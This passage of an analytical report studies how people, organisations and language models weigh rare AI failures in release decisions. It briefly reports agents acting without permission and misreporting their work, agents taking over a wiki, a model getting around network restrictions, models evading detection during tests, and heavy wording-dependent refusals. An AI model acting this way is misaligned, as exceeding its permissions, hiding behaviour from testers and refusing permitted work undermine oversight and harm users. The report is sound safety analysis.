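Small samples explain part of the reversal, since most people saw rare outcomes less often than the true probabilities would predict. But the pattern remained after Ert and Trautmann accounted for the outcomes each person had drawn. They then asked 32 new people to estimate the probabilities after sampling. The average estimate was 34% when the true chance of winning was 10%, and 78% when it was 90%. If people in the first experiment had similar beliefs and acted on them, sampling should have made the unlikely prize more attractive than a known 10% chance, but it made it less attractive. Ert and Trautmann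 suggest that seeing an option succeed repeatedly changes how people feel about its uncertainty as well as what they believe about the option.

An AI system that nearly always works resembles the 90% option. The finding suggests that a few dozen good runs could make a developer prefer it to an alternative with a published failure rate, even if the developer would admit real doubt when asked for a number. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiment involved small prizes and no losses, and a 90% success rate is very different from 99.98%.

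### More information and the shape of the error

If ambiguity is the problem, more data should help. *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes* reports the best test of this. The details here come from an earlier version, *Learning under ambiguity* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013). In the experiment, 64 finance students priced options on anonymous stocks that had just joined the New York Stock Exchange. An option paid €20 if the stock made a specified move on its 21st trading day, such as rising by more than 0.5%, falling by more than 0.5%, or staying in between. Students saw no price history, five days of it, or twenty.

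Baillon and colleagues separated what people believed from how they used their beliefs. In their model, the decision weight on the better outcome is

weight = (a − b)/2 + (1 − a) × probability

for any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The index a measures insensitivity to likelihood. At 0 the weight moves one for one with probability, and at 1 all uncertain events get the same weight. The index b measures pessimism, which lowers every weight by the same amount. Someone who maximises expected utility has both at zero.

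With no history, the median asking price was €8.50 for the option on a rise and €7.50 for the option on the middle range, or €16 for the pair. A single option covering both events had a median price of €12.50. With twenty days of history, the gap was smaller, with the pair at €15 and the single option at €13.50. Median insensitivity also fell, from 0.32 to 0.19. Five days of history made no clear difference, perhaps because new stocks are volatile in their first week.

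Pessimism was close to zero throughout and did not fall as people got more information. Those who started out more pessimistic than others tended to stay that way. After correction for both indices, beliefs moved towards the true frequencies of the 328 stocks in the study. So a person can have roughly the right probability and still not use it properly.

Insensitivity matters for release because the decision depends on differences between small probabilities. With a at 0.19 and b at 0, a catastrophe with a probability of 0.0001 would get a weight of 9.51%, and one with a probability of 0.001 would get 9.58%. This chooser would treat the two systems almost alike, although the first is worth releasing and the second would be ruinous. The weights are not believable at such low probabilities, because the researchers studied events with probabilities of roughly a third and treat the straight line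 as an approximation. Still, people who have trouble distinguishing 30% from 40% probably won't do better with 0.01% and 0.1% unless someone works out the consequences for them.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Howard Raiffa published an early objection to ambiguity aversion in 1961. Suppose the known urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red, and the player can bet on white. The other urn holds 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. If she flips a fair coin and bets on green for heads and yellow for tails, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. This is better than her 49% chance with white, so an ambiguity-averse player who can flip a coin has no reason to bet on white.

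Once the coin has landed, she may want to change her plan. Suppose she uses maxmin and thinks the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 green balls. If the coin shows heads, she is holding a bet on green, which in the worst case wins only 40% of the time, so she wants to switch to white, which wins 49% of the time. If it shows tails, she wants to switch for the same reason. However the coin falls, she will abandon a plan worth 50% for a bet worth 49%. This is dynamic inconsistency. It also gives her a reason to refuse free information, because she does better by her own standard if nobody tells her how the coin landed until it is too late to switch. A person who maximises expected utility with one prior never expects free information to make her worse off.

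The same problem arises in the worked example. Suppose a developer uses alpha-maxmin with α at one half and, before any tests, considers the plan "run 500 tests and release if they are all clean". Under the uniform prior, the plan has a 1 in 501 chance of leading to release, so its expected loss is 1,842 / 501, or about 3.7 units per use. Under the confident prior, it gains about 52. The plan is therefore worth about +24, and the developer adopts it. Once the 500 tests come back clean, the factor of 1/501 no longer applies and release is worth −894, so the developer refuses to release despite the plan. This happens for any α between about 3% and 93%.

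Defenders reply that a developer who foresees the change of mind can sign a binding release rule before testing, or refuse to make plans they would later abandon. Some updating rules also keep people to their original plans, but the update then depends on the plan as well as the evidence. Critics consider this a serious drawback of avoiding a single prior.

Another way to judge the dispute is to see what people choose after hearing the arguments. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) offered students Raiffa's bet on white, green or yellow for $10. Some students also had a fourth option, in which another student flipped a coin and the experimenters set the bet to match, so nobody could change their mind afterwards. Some watched two short videos before choosing. One explained that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of colors,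 and the other explained that the chance is still unknown once the coin has landed.

| Options | Chose white, no videos | Chose white, both videos |
|---|---|---|
| White, green or yellow | 45% | 58% |
| The same, plus the coin | 37% | 23% |

Fewer people chose white after the videos when the coin was available, which makes white a mistake under both expected utility and the standard models of ambiguity aversion. The share choosing white did not fall when there was no coin and white was a mistake only under expected utility. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find ambiguity aversion appealing on reflection.

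The evidence for this is modest. The rise from 45% to 58% was not statistically significant, and the fall from 37% to 23% was borderline. The difference between 58% and 23% was significant, but the researchers thought of that test only after seeing the data. When students without the coin option watched only the video arguing for flipping, 27% chose white, so their considered view may depend on which arguments they hear. Of those without the coin option, 17% said the videos had made their preferences less clear.

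The case for caution rests on the objection that a Bayesian must supply numbers nobody can justify, rather than on such votes. In the worked example, the equal weights matter fairly little, since the Bayesian would have had to give the uniform prior a weight of 93% before the tests to withhold the system. The choice of priors matters much more. Suppose the developer also considers a third possibility, that the failure rate is exactly 0.001. Such a system would pass 500 runs 61% of the time, so passing them is only weak evidence against this possibility. If it has a weight of 4.5% before the tests, and the other two priors share the rest equally, the expected failure rate after the tests reaches break-even. A developer who can't say whether the right weight is 1% or 10% has no Bayesian answer to give, and withholding the system is then hardly irrational.

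Maxmin doesn't require the developer to choose the weight, but its result depends even more on the list of priors. If the developer allows for the third possibility and never discards a prior, its expected failure rate stays at 0.001 no matter how many clean runs follow. The maxmin developer would then withhold whether it had seen 500 clean runs or 500 million.

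## Users of AI agents and AI models as decision makers

After a release, users of an AI agent face a smaller version of the developer's choice every day when they decide whether to check each action or let the agent work alone. Most have only their own experience to go on. If they behave like participants in the laboratory experiments, months without a disaster will lead them to act as if disasters were less likely than they are.

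### People who have lived through a failure

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence so far in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work and sorted the complaints into 23 kinds of failure, such as acting without asking or reporting work the agent had not done. In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users each read five scenarios of about 150 words, each describing a different kind of failure. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again.

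The next table compares the resulting 365 evaluations, after adjusting for differences between participants and between kinds of failure.

| The participant | Evaluations | Severity, compared with the first row | Willingness to delegate, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced the failure | 187 | – | – |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | 0.60 higher | 0.87 lower |
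| Found it implausible | 64 | 0.84 higher | 0.98 lower |

People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues liken this to the description–experience gap, but the resemblance is loose. In the laboratory, the gap arises largely because many people who sample outcomes never see the rare one. In this study, the participants who were less concerned had seen the failure, and they rated its severity rather than its likelihood. They had also read the same descriptions as everyone else.

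Several other explanations fit the results at least as well. The failures people had experienced may really have been mild. Someone whose agent once renamed a file without asking is thinking of a less alarming case than someone who can only imagine the scenario. People who count small lapses as failures will also report more failures and rate them as less serious.

Experienced users may also know how to recover from a failure. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the work by hand and now reviews every change before accepting it. The participant called the failure slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues suggest that such remedies lead people to rate failures as less severe.

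Selection could also produce this pattern. The participants used agents very often, averaging 4.73 on a five-point frequency scale. Someone who gave up on agents after losing a database would probably not have qualified. The study can't separate these explanations because it observed each person only once and didn't record how much damage the earlier failures did.

Users also learn little about catastrophes from their own experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery had experienced it, but only one of 14 had experienced a leak of private information. Participants also expected more severe kinds of failure to be harder to notice, so some may have had a serious failure without knowing it. They had trouble recalling failures without prompting, too. When asked at the start to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and together they mentioned 14 of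 the 23 kinds. After reading the scenarios, at least one participant reported having experienced each kind.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent take all its actions without their approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

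Users of AI agents seem to replace checking every step with watching the agent and stepping in. This works when an agent is drifting off course, but not when a single command wipes the records, because they are gone before the user can interrupt.

Some of the increase may have nothing to do with trust in the agent's safety. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so users may have been adjusting the product to their liking. The comparison also leaves out people who stopped using Claude Code. Suppose 1,000 people start, and 200 always let the agent run freely while 800 never do. If 500 of the cautious users leave and everyone else stays, the share who let it run freely rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

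Even if users' trust does grow, that could be reasonable. A user with 750 clean sessions has good evidence that catastrophes are not common, since the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. But at a failure rate of 0.0002, which makes release a bad bet in the worked example, 86% of such users would never have seen a catastrophe.

A developer can pool sessions from all its users. Another Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. If catastrophes occurred at a rate of 0.0002 per session, those sessions would contain about 80 of them, and only about one person in 2,900 would have had one. Eighty is enough to estimate the rate fairly well, but the developer would still have to recognise the catastrophes in the logs. Counts of approvals and interruptions don't show how often an approved action did harm.

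How often people approve an agent's actions may not show how carefully they check the dangerous ones. In the autonomy study, only 0.8% of tool calls, the steps in which an agent acts through other software, appeared to be irreversible. People could approve nearly all the others without reading them and still check these closely.

### Catching one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 5,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.98%.

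Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

If every catastrophe in the worked example first appeared as a request for approval, reviewers who catch 13.6% of them would lower a failure rate of 0.0002 to about 0.00017, which is still above break-even. Reviewers would have to catch a quarter of the dangerous commands to make release worthwhile.

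The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may be more careful. The fall within a session may occur because a run of harmless requests makes people stop expecting a harmful one, but tiredness would have the same effect. Testers who click quickly may get through more requests. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

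That check became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, so an AI classifier now makes many of the decisions that users used to make. Later approval rates will be weaker evidence of users' trust.

### Language models that learn from outcomes

Language models also read test results and advise people on them, so it matters how they weigh rare outcomes. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave two small models and 110 people the repeated version of the laboratory task. Each chooser faced one of four problems for 100 rounds and saw both options' payoffs after every round. In two of the problems, one option always gave zero and the other was a gamble with a 10% chance of a large outcome.

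The models received their past results either as an ordinary chat or as a full list repeated before each choice. The table shows how often each chooser took the gamble.

| Chooser | Usually gains 1, sometimes loses 10 | Usually loses 1, sometimes gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% |
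| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |

The first gamble loses 0.1 per round on average and the second gains 0.1, so people and models both chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it was. But the models' choices followed the last round's results more closely. Across all four problems, picking whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and format, and 67% of people's. The models avoided the first gamble right after a large loss but went back to it almost immediately. People's choices showed the slower wave that Plonsky had found in earlier experiments.

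A decision maker that follows the last-round rule takes the first gamble 90% of the time, however large the occasional loss is. With a failure rate of 0.0002, it would run the system 99.98% of the time and hold back only in the round after a catastrophe.

This result is the least likely to hold for current models. Both models date from 2024, and they had to answer with a single letter, so they could not work out an average in writing. It may still be a warning for developers who use small, fast models to make one-word decisions.

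### Stated odds and lists of outcomes

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on single choices. Some choices stated the odds, and others showed a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes instead. An AI model reading a test log is in much the same position as one reading such a list.

The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, chose much like someone who always maximises the expected payoff. The correlation with such a person's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, below 0.5 for the leading conversational models, and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was probably so low because the researchers had picked problems on which people tend to depart from expected value. Replacing the odds with a list changed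 the leading reasoning models' choices moderately and the conversational models' choices a great deal. The choices of smaller open reasoning models also changed considerably.

Ge and colleagues then estimated how each chooser weighed probabilities. In the next table, 1 means no distortion, numbers below 1 mean too much weight on small probabilities, and numbers above 1 mean too little.

| Chooser | Odds stated | Outcomes listed |
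|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 (conversational) | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-Chat (conversational) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

People gave small probabilities less weight when they saw a list, consistent with the laboratory gap. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave them more weight, so a large difference between the two formats doesn't mean that a model has the human bias. The estimates are rough because they come from only three pairs of options and the fitted model poorly describes the conversational models' choices from lists.

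Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and more of them now reason before answering. That should reduce errors in weighing the outcomes on a list, but it won't add outcomes that are missing from the list. A model that assumed a failure rate of zero after 500 runs without a failure would calculate a gain of 150 units per use and recommend release. To give better advice, it would have to work out which failure rates the runs can't rule out. These experiments did not test whether models do this.

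### Risk attitudes of newer models

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) tested more recent models. It measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a chooser finds as good as a gamble. A chooser who cares only about the average payoff should switch from a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and otherwise nothing, to a sure amount at about 10 tokens. The sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so such a chooser would score about 9.5.

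GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, which means it gave up some expected value for safety. GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. Older models could also calculate expected values, but they more often based their choices on the story around a gamble instead of the numbers. Among answers that maximised expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

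This trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models among the nine tested, and it was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. It valued the token gamble at 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person. Kimi K3's values were 9.60 and 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same value for both. Opus 5 was less stable than its rivals, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as more stable. When they repeated the same question, its certainty equivalent varied by about 0.31 tokens, against no more than 0.034 for the three other models in that test.

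The models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. When the average value of a gamble increased from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount on that value rose from about 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from zero to about 8%. A developer who tested an AI adviser only on small decisions would therefore misjudge how it handles large ones.

Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, refused to answer so often that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about how much autonomy to give an AI system, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. An adviser this sensitive to wording would be hard to rely on, whatever its attitude to risk.

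The choice of model could therefore affect a release decision, just as the choice of person could. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models steer a drone, assess patients and invest money. In each task, the model first rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act, which separates a model that misses a danger from one that accepts it. Five of the six kept the same order from most to least cautious across the three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. A consistent ranking of five models, with the sixth left out, is limited evidence that risk attitude is a general trait.

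A model that maximises expected value would apply the break-even rule correctly if given the failure rate and the loss. It might not check whether 1,000,000 units is the right loss to assign to a catastrophe. The newer models tended to ignore the story, which suggests that many would not check. Opus 5's answers more often mentioned duties and indirect effects that the stated numbers left out.

None of this shows how current models treat very rare events. Every gamble in the November benchmark had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues list low-probability catastrophes among the cases still to study. The longest list that Ge and colleagues used had 100 outcomes, so it couldn't show an event rarer than 1% in its true proportion. A model's answers about lotteries may also poorly predict what it does as an agent, as Mythos 5's answers about attacks poorly predicted its actions in AISI's simulations.

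## How organisations turn test results into release decisions

An organisation that has never had a catastrophe has little direct experience to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations cope with this. Some study a single event in detail and collect accounts from people who saw different parts of it. Others also learn from near misses and from events that staff imagine. An airline that has never had a collision can still count the times its aircraft came too close to others.

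March and colleagues point out that staff can agree on a lesson and still be wrong. A near collision may show that the passengers almost died, or that the pilots and controllers did their jobs. Both descriptions are accurate, so the airline can't tell from the event alone how worried to be.

The 500 clean runs in the worked example could have the same problem. Suppose the agent tried to wipe the records in five of them, but its test account lacked permission, so the grader recorded five passes. If one real account in 50 has that permission, the failure rate in real use is about 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is above break-even. This estimate is rough, since five attempts in 500 runs are consistent with an attempt rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. But a developer who reads only the pass marks would have no reason to make the estimate.

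### Near misses that look like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such events in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to evaluate a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Each participant read one of three endings. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be aligned favourably. In the third, the sun was aligned differently and the spacecraft was lost.

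The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants judged the manager who was lucky about as favourably as the one whose mission had no problems, and more favourably than the one who lost the spacecraft.

In further experiments, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the chance of damage. Earlier survival shouldn't affect the decision if people know the odds, but if they don't, it is some evidence that storms are less dangerous than they feared, so a Bayesian would also become a little more willing to drive. The spacecraft manager's luck was different because it exposed a flaw that a smooth mission would have left hidden.

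Developers also have to decide which events count as warnings. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026, and that company officials knew but did not disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The second reason is weak if the aim is to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, because each repeat adds evidence.

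In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports on unexpected model behaviour, starting with six cases. It cautioned that these cases do not show how often misalignment occurs. To estimate that, readers would also need to know how many runs OpenAI had searched. They had that number for Anthropic's review, which covered 141,006 runs.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, added his *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* to its report. He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about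 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle had flown 24 times before without such a loss. By the formula for clean results, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate was 11.7% per flight, so the flight record could neither support nor refute the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. A shuttle with that loss rate would almost always complete 24 flights safely, but one with the engineers' rate of 1 in 100 would also do so 79% of the time. The likelihood ratio was 0.79, which barely favours the managers. After the accident, the full record of 25 flights favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

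Other evidence was available before the accident. Feynman cites a safety officer who had examined nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. This record served as a prior and was far more informative than 24 flights.

The shuttle also had near misses before a failed booster rocket joint destroyed Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints, once burning a third of the way through a ring. NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers did not understand.

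The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the rings. The commission later criticised the way people had looked for a link with temperature, which was to compare only the flights with damaged rings. Those flights showed no clear pattern. Including the undamaged flights changes the picture, because only 3 of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had damage, compared with all 4 of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 0.3%. (That figure overstates the evidence slightly, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.)

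A developer can make the same comparison with AI test runs. If minor failures cluster in long runs or in runs with internet access, the clean runs under other conditions are part of the evidence for that pattern.

### Racing against another developer

NASA's managers were under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, and AI developers face pressure from rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs and chose between "safe" and "unsafe" development in each round. A safe choice moved them forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race.

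Unsafe choices also increased a player's chance of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. For someone who always chose the unsafe option, that chance reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both preregistered questions produced null results. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate set of gambles, did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

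The researchers then explored what did predict unsafe choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest predictor was the opponent's last move. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move as after a safe one. Falling behind also seemed to matter. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds rose by about a third for each step a player was behind.

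The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in the full model that accounted for players' first choices, and not significant (p = 0.113) in the full model that did not. The estimates imply that being ahead slightly raised a player's odds of making another unsafe choice when the player had just made one and the opponent had not. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophic AI failure would mostly harm other people.

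Still, developers' own documents describe similar pressures. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In an essay of November 30, 2026, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Unlike players in the experiment, who saw their opponent's last move, a developer has to guess what its rivals are doing and may overestimate how much risk they are taking.

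### What the developers' rules require

Most leading developers have published rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Twelve companies published or updated such rules in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these commitments are voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, is one of the more detailed examples. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

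In one framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. But the framework doesn't specify what probability OpenAI would accept. It requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels" after allowing for a safety margin, and OpenAI judges all the evidence holistically to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which overlaps with this one, similarly requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks.

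Organisations have a practical reason to leave out the number. If each use of a model brings a benefit of one cent, release pays only if a $1 billion incident happens less than once in 100 billion uses. Confirming a rate that low by counting failures would take about 300 billion runs without an incident.

OpenAI instead sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In the top tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If testers can show that a model lacks the ability to cause a harm, they don't need to know how often it would try. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to bring them out.

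OpenAI has treated models as having a dangerous ability when testers couldn't rule it out, even without direct evidence of the ability. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe. It makes sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, which is the reasoning behind the loss ratio. But the same rule would prevent every release if it were applied to failure rates, because no number of clean runs can rule out a low enough rate.

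Developers usually still release a model when tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The decision then depends on how well the safeguards work, which the developer also has to test.

The approach is least convincing for loss of control. OpenAI's middle tier for that risk includes the ability to reliably evade detection across a range of tests. A model with this ability might show no sign of it when tested, just as a model that recognises a test can behave unusually well. Testers would then expect a clean result from both a harmless model and a very capable one.

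Anthropic also relies more on argument than on fixed numbers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi describes the company's 2026 policy as built on flexibility and a "strong argument", with a report on overall risk every three to six months. He concludes that outsiders mainly have to trust Anthropic, because it can change the policy at any time.

The final decision usually stays inside the company. At OpenAI, an advisory group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of policies from 2025, describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, where internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

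### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times between August and November 2026. OpenAI explained the first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its wider approach, including the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives more background on GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the length of a second halt. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* covers the most recent delay.

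| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 (announced) | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident, and early signs that the model Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| September 20 | OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had got around network restrictions and gained limited internet access |
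| September 28 | OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns, including unauthorised behaviour |
| November 30 (announced) | Anthropic delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks | A higher safety standard, not an incident |

OpenAI's two training pauses followed incidents. This fits research on near misses, which finds that organisations react more readily to visible failures than to the possibility of unseen ones. Anthropic's delay is an exception, at least by its own account. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. So rivalry does not determine every decision, although both companies want rules that would also bind their competitors.

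The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to the worked example because it concerned what the model tended to do as well as what it was able to do. OpenAI says it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. To check that decision, an outsider would need to know how many test runs there were, how often the model exceeded its authority in them, and what rate would have been low enough to release it.

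### Which errors the remedies correct

Organisations can make several different mistakes with the same test result, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | Error it can correct | Error it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stated bounds and sample sizes | Reading "no failures" as "no risk" | Tests that don't resemble real use |
| Criteria fixed in advance | Changing the standard after seeing the results | A standard that was wrong from the start |
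| Staged release | Tests that missed real conditions | Failures too rare to appear in the early stages |
| Safety cases | Gaps between separate pieces of evidence | An argument written to justify a decision already made |
| Outside evaluators | Developers judging their own work | Too few tests, whoever runs them |

The easiest remedy is to report the upper bound on the failure rate with the break-even rate. The developer in the worked example could write "0 failures in 500 independent runs, 95% upper bound 0.6%, break-even rate 0.015%". A board member who read only "no catastrophic failures" could not tell that the tests fall short, but with these figures they could see that the upper bound is about forty times the break-even rate.

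Anthropic published a post on building safety evaluations in November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company advises developers to state the statistical uncertainty of their results and document their test set-up so that others can repeat it. Anthropic also admits that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

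Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that Anthropic wants developers to start from a clear question and to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Measuring both makes it harder for a model to look safe by refusing everything. It also provides evidence about the losses from an overcautious release, which are an input to the break-even calculation.

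### Rules fixed before the tests

A stated bound on the failure rate is misleading if the developer keeps testing until a set of runs has no failures. A system with a failure rate of 0.001 has a 61% chance of completing 500 runs without a failure. If the developer can run up to three such sets and report only the best, the chance of having a failure-free set to show the board rises to 94%. Writing the decision rule beforehand and recording every set of runs prevents this.

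Fixed rules can also settle what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI describes such a rule for the system that monitors its models. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Because the company set this default in advance, nobody has to argue for a pause while a costly training run is under way.

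A developer can change the safety rules it sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level of its safety standards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released an ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, without meeting the original promise in full. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the 2023 version had promised.

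Some changes of this kind are reasonable, since a rule from 2023 may not suit a model from 2025. But it is hard to tell whether a new rule is better or just more convenient. OpenAI's governance framework requires the company to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. That makes a change visible but doesn't prevent it. According to Zvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, critics of Anthropic's 2026 policy say the company went further and gave up its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is low enough.

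### Releasing in stages

A small first release gives the developer evidence from real use, which no test can fully reproduce. OpenAI moves its models from sandboxed research to internal use and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each step. As described earlier, internal use has revealed failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

Suppose the developer in the worked example first allows 10,000 uses and stops at the first catastrophe. The next table compares this with a full release of a million uses.

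| True failure rate | Chance that the first stage is clean | Expected catastrophes in the first stage | Expected catastrophes in a full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 90% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 37% | 0.63 | 100 |
| 0.0002 | 14% | 0.86 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1.0 | 1,000 |

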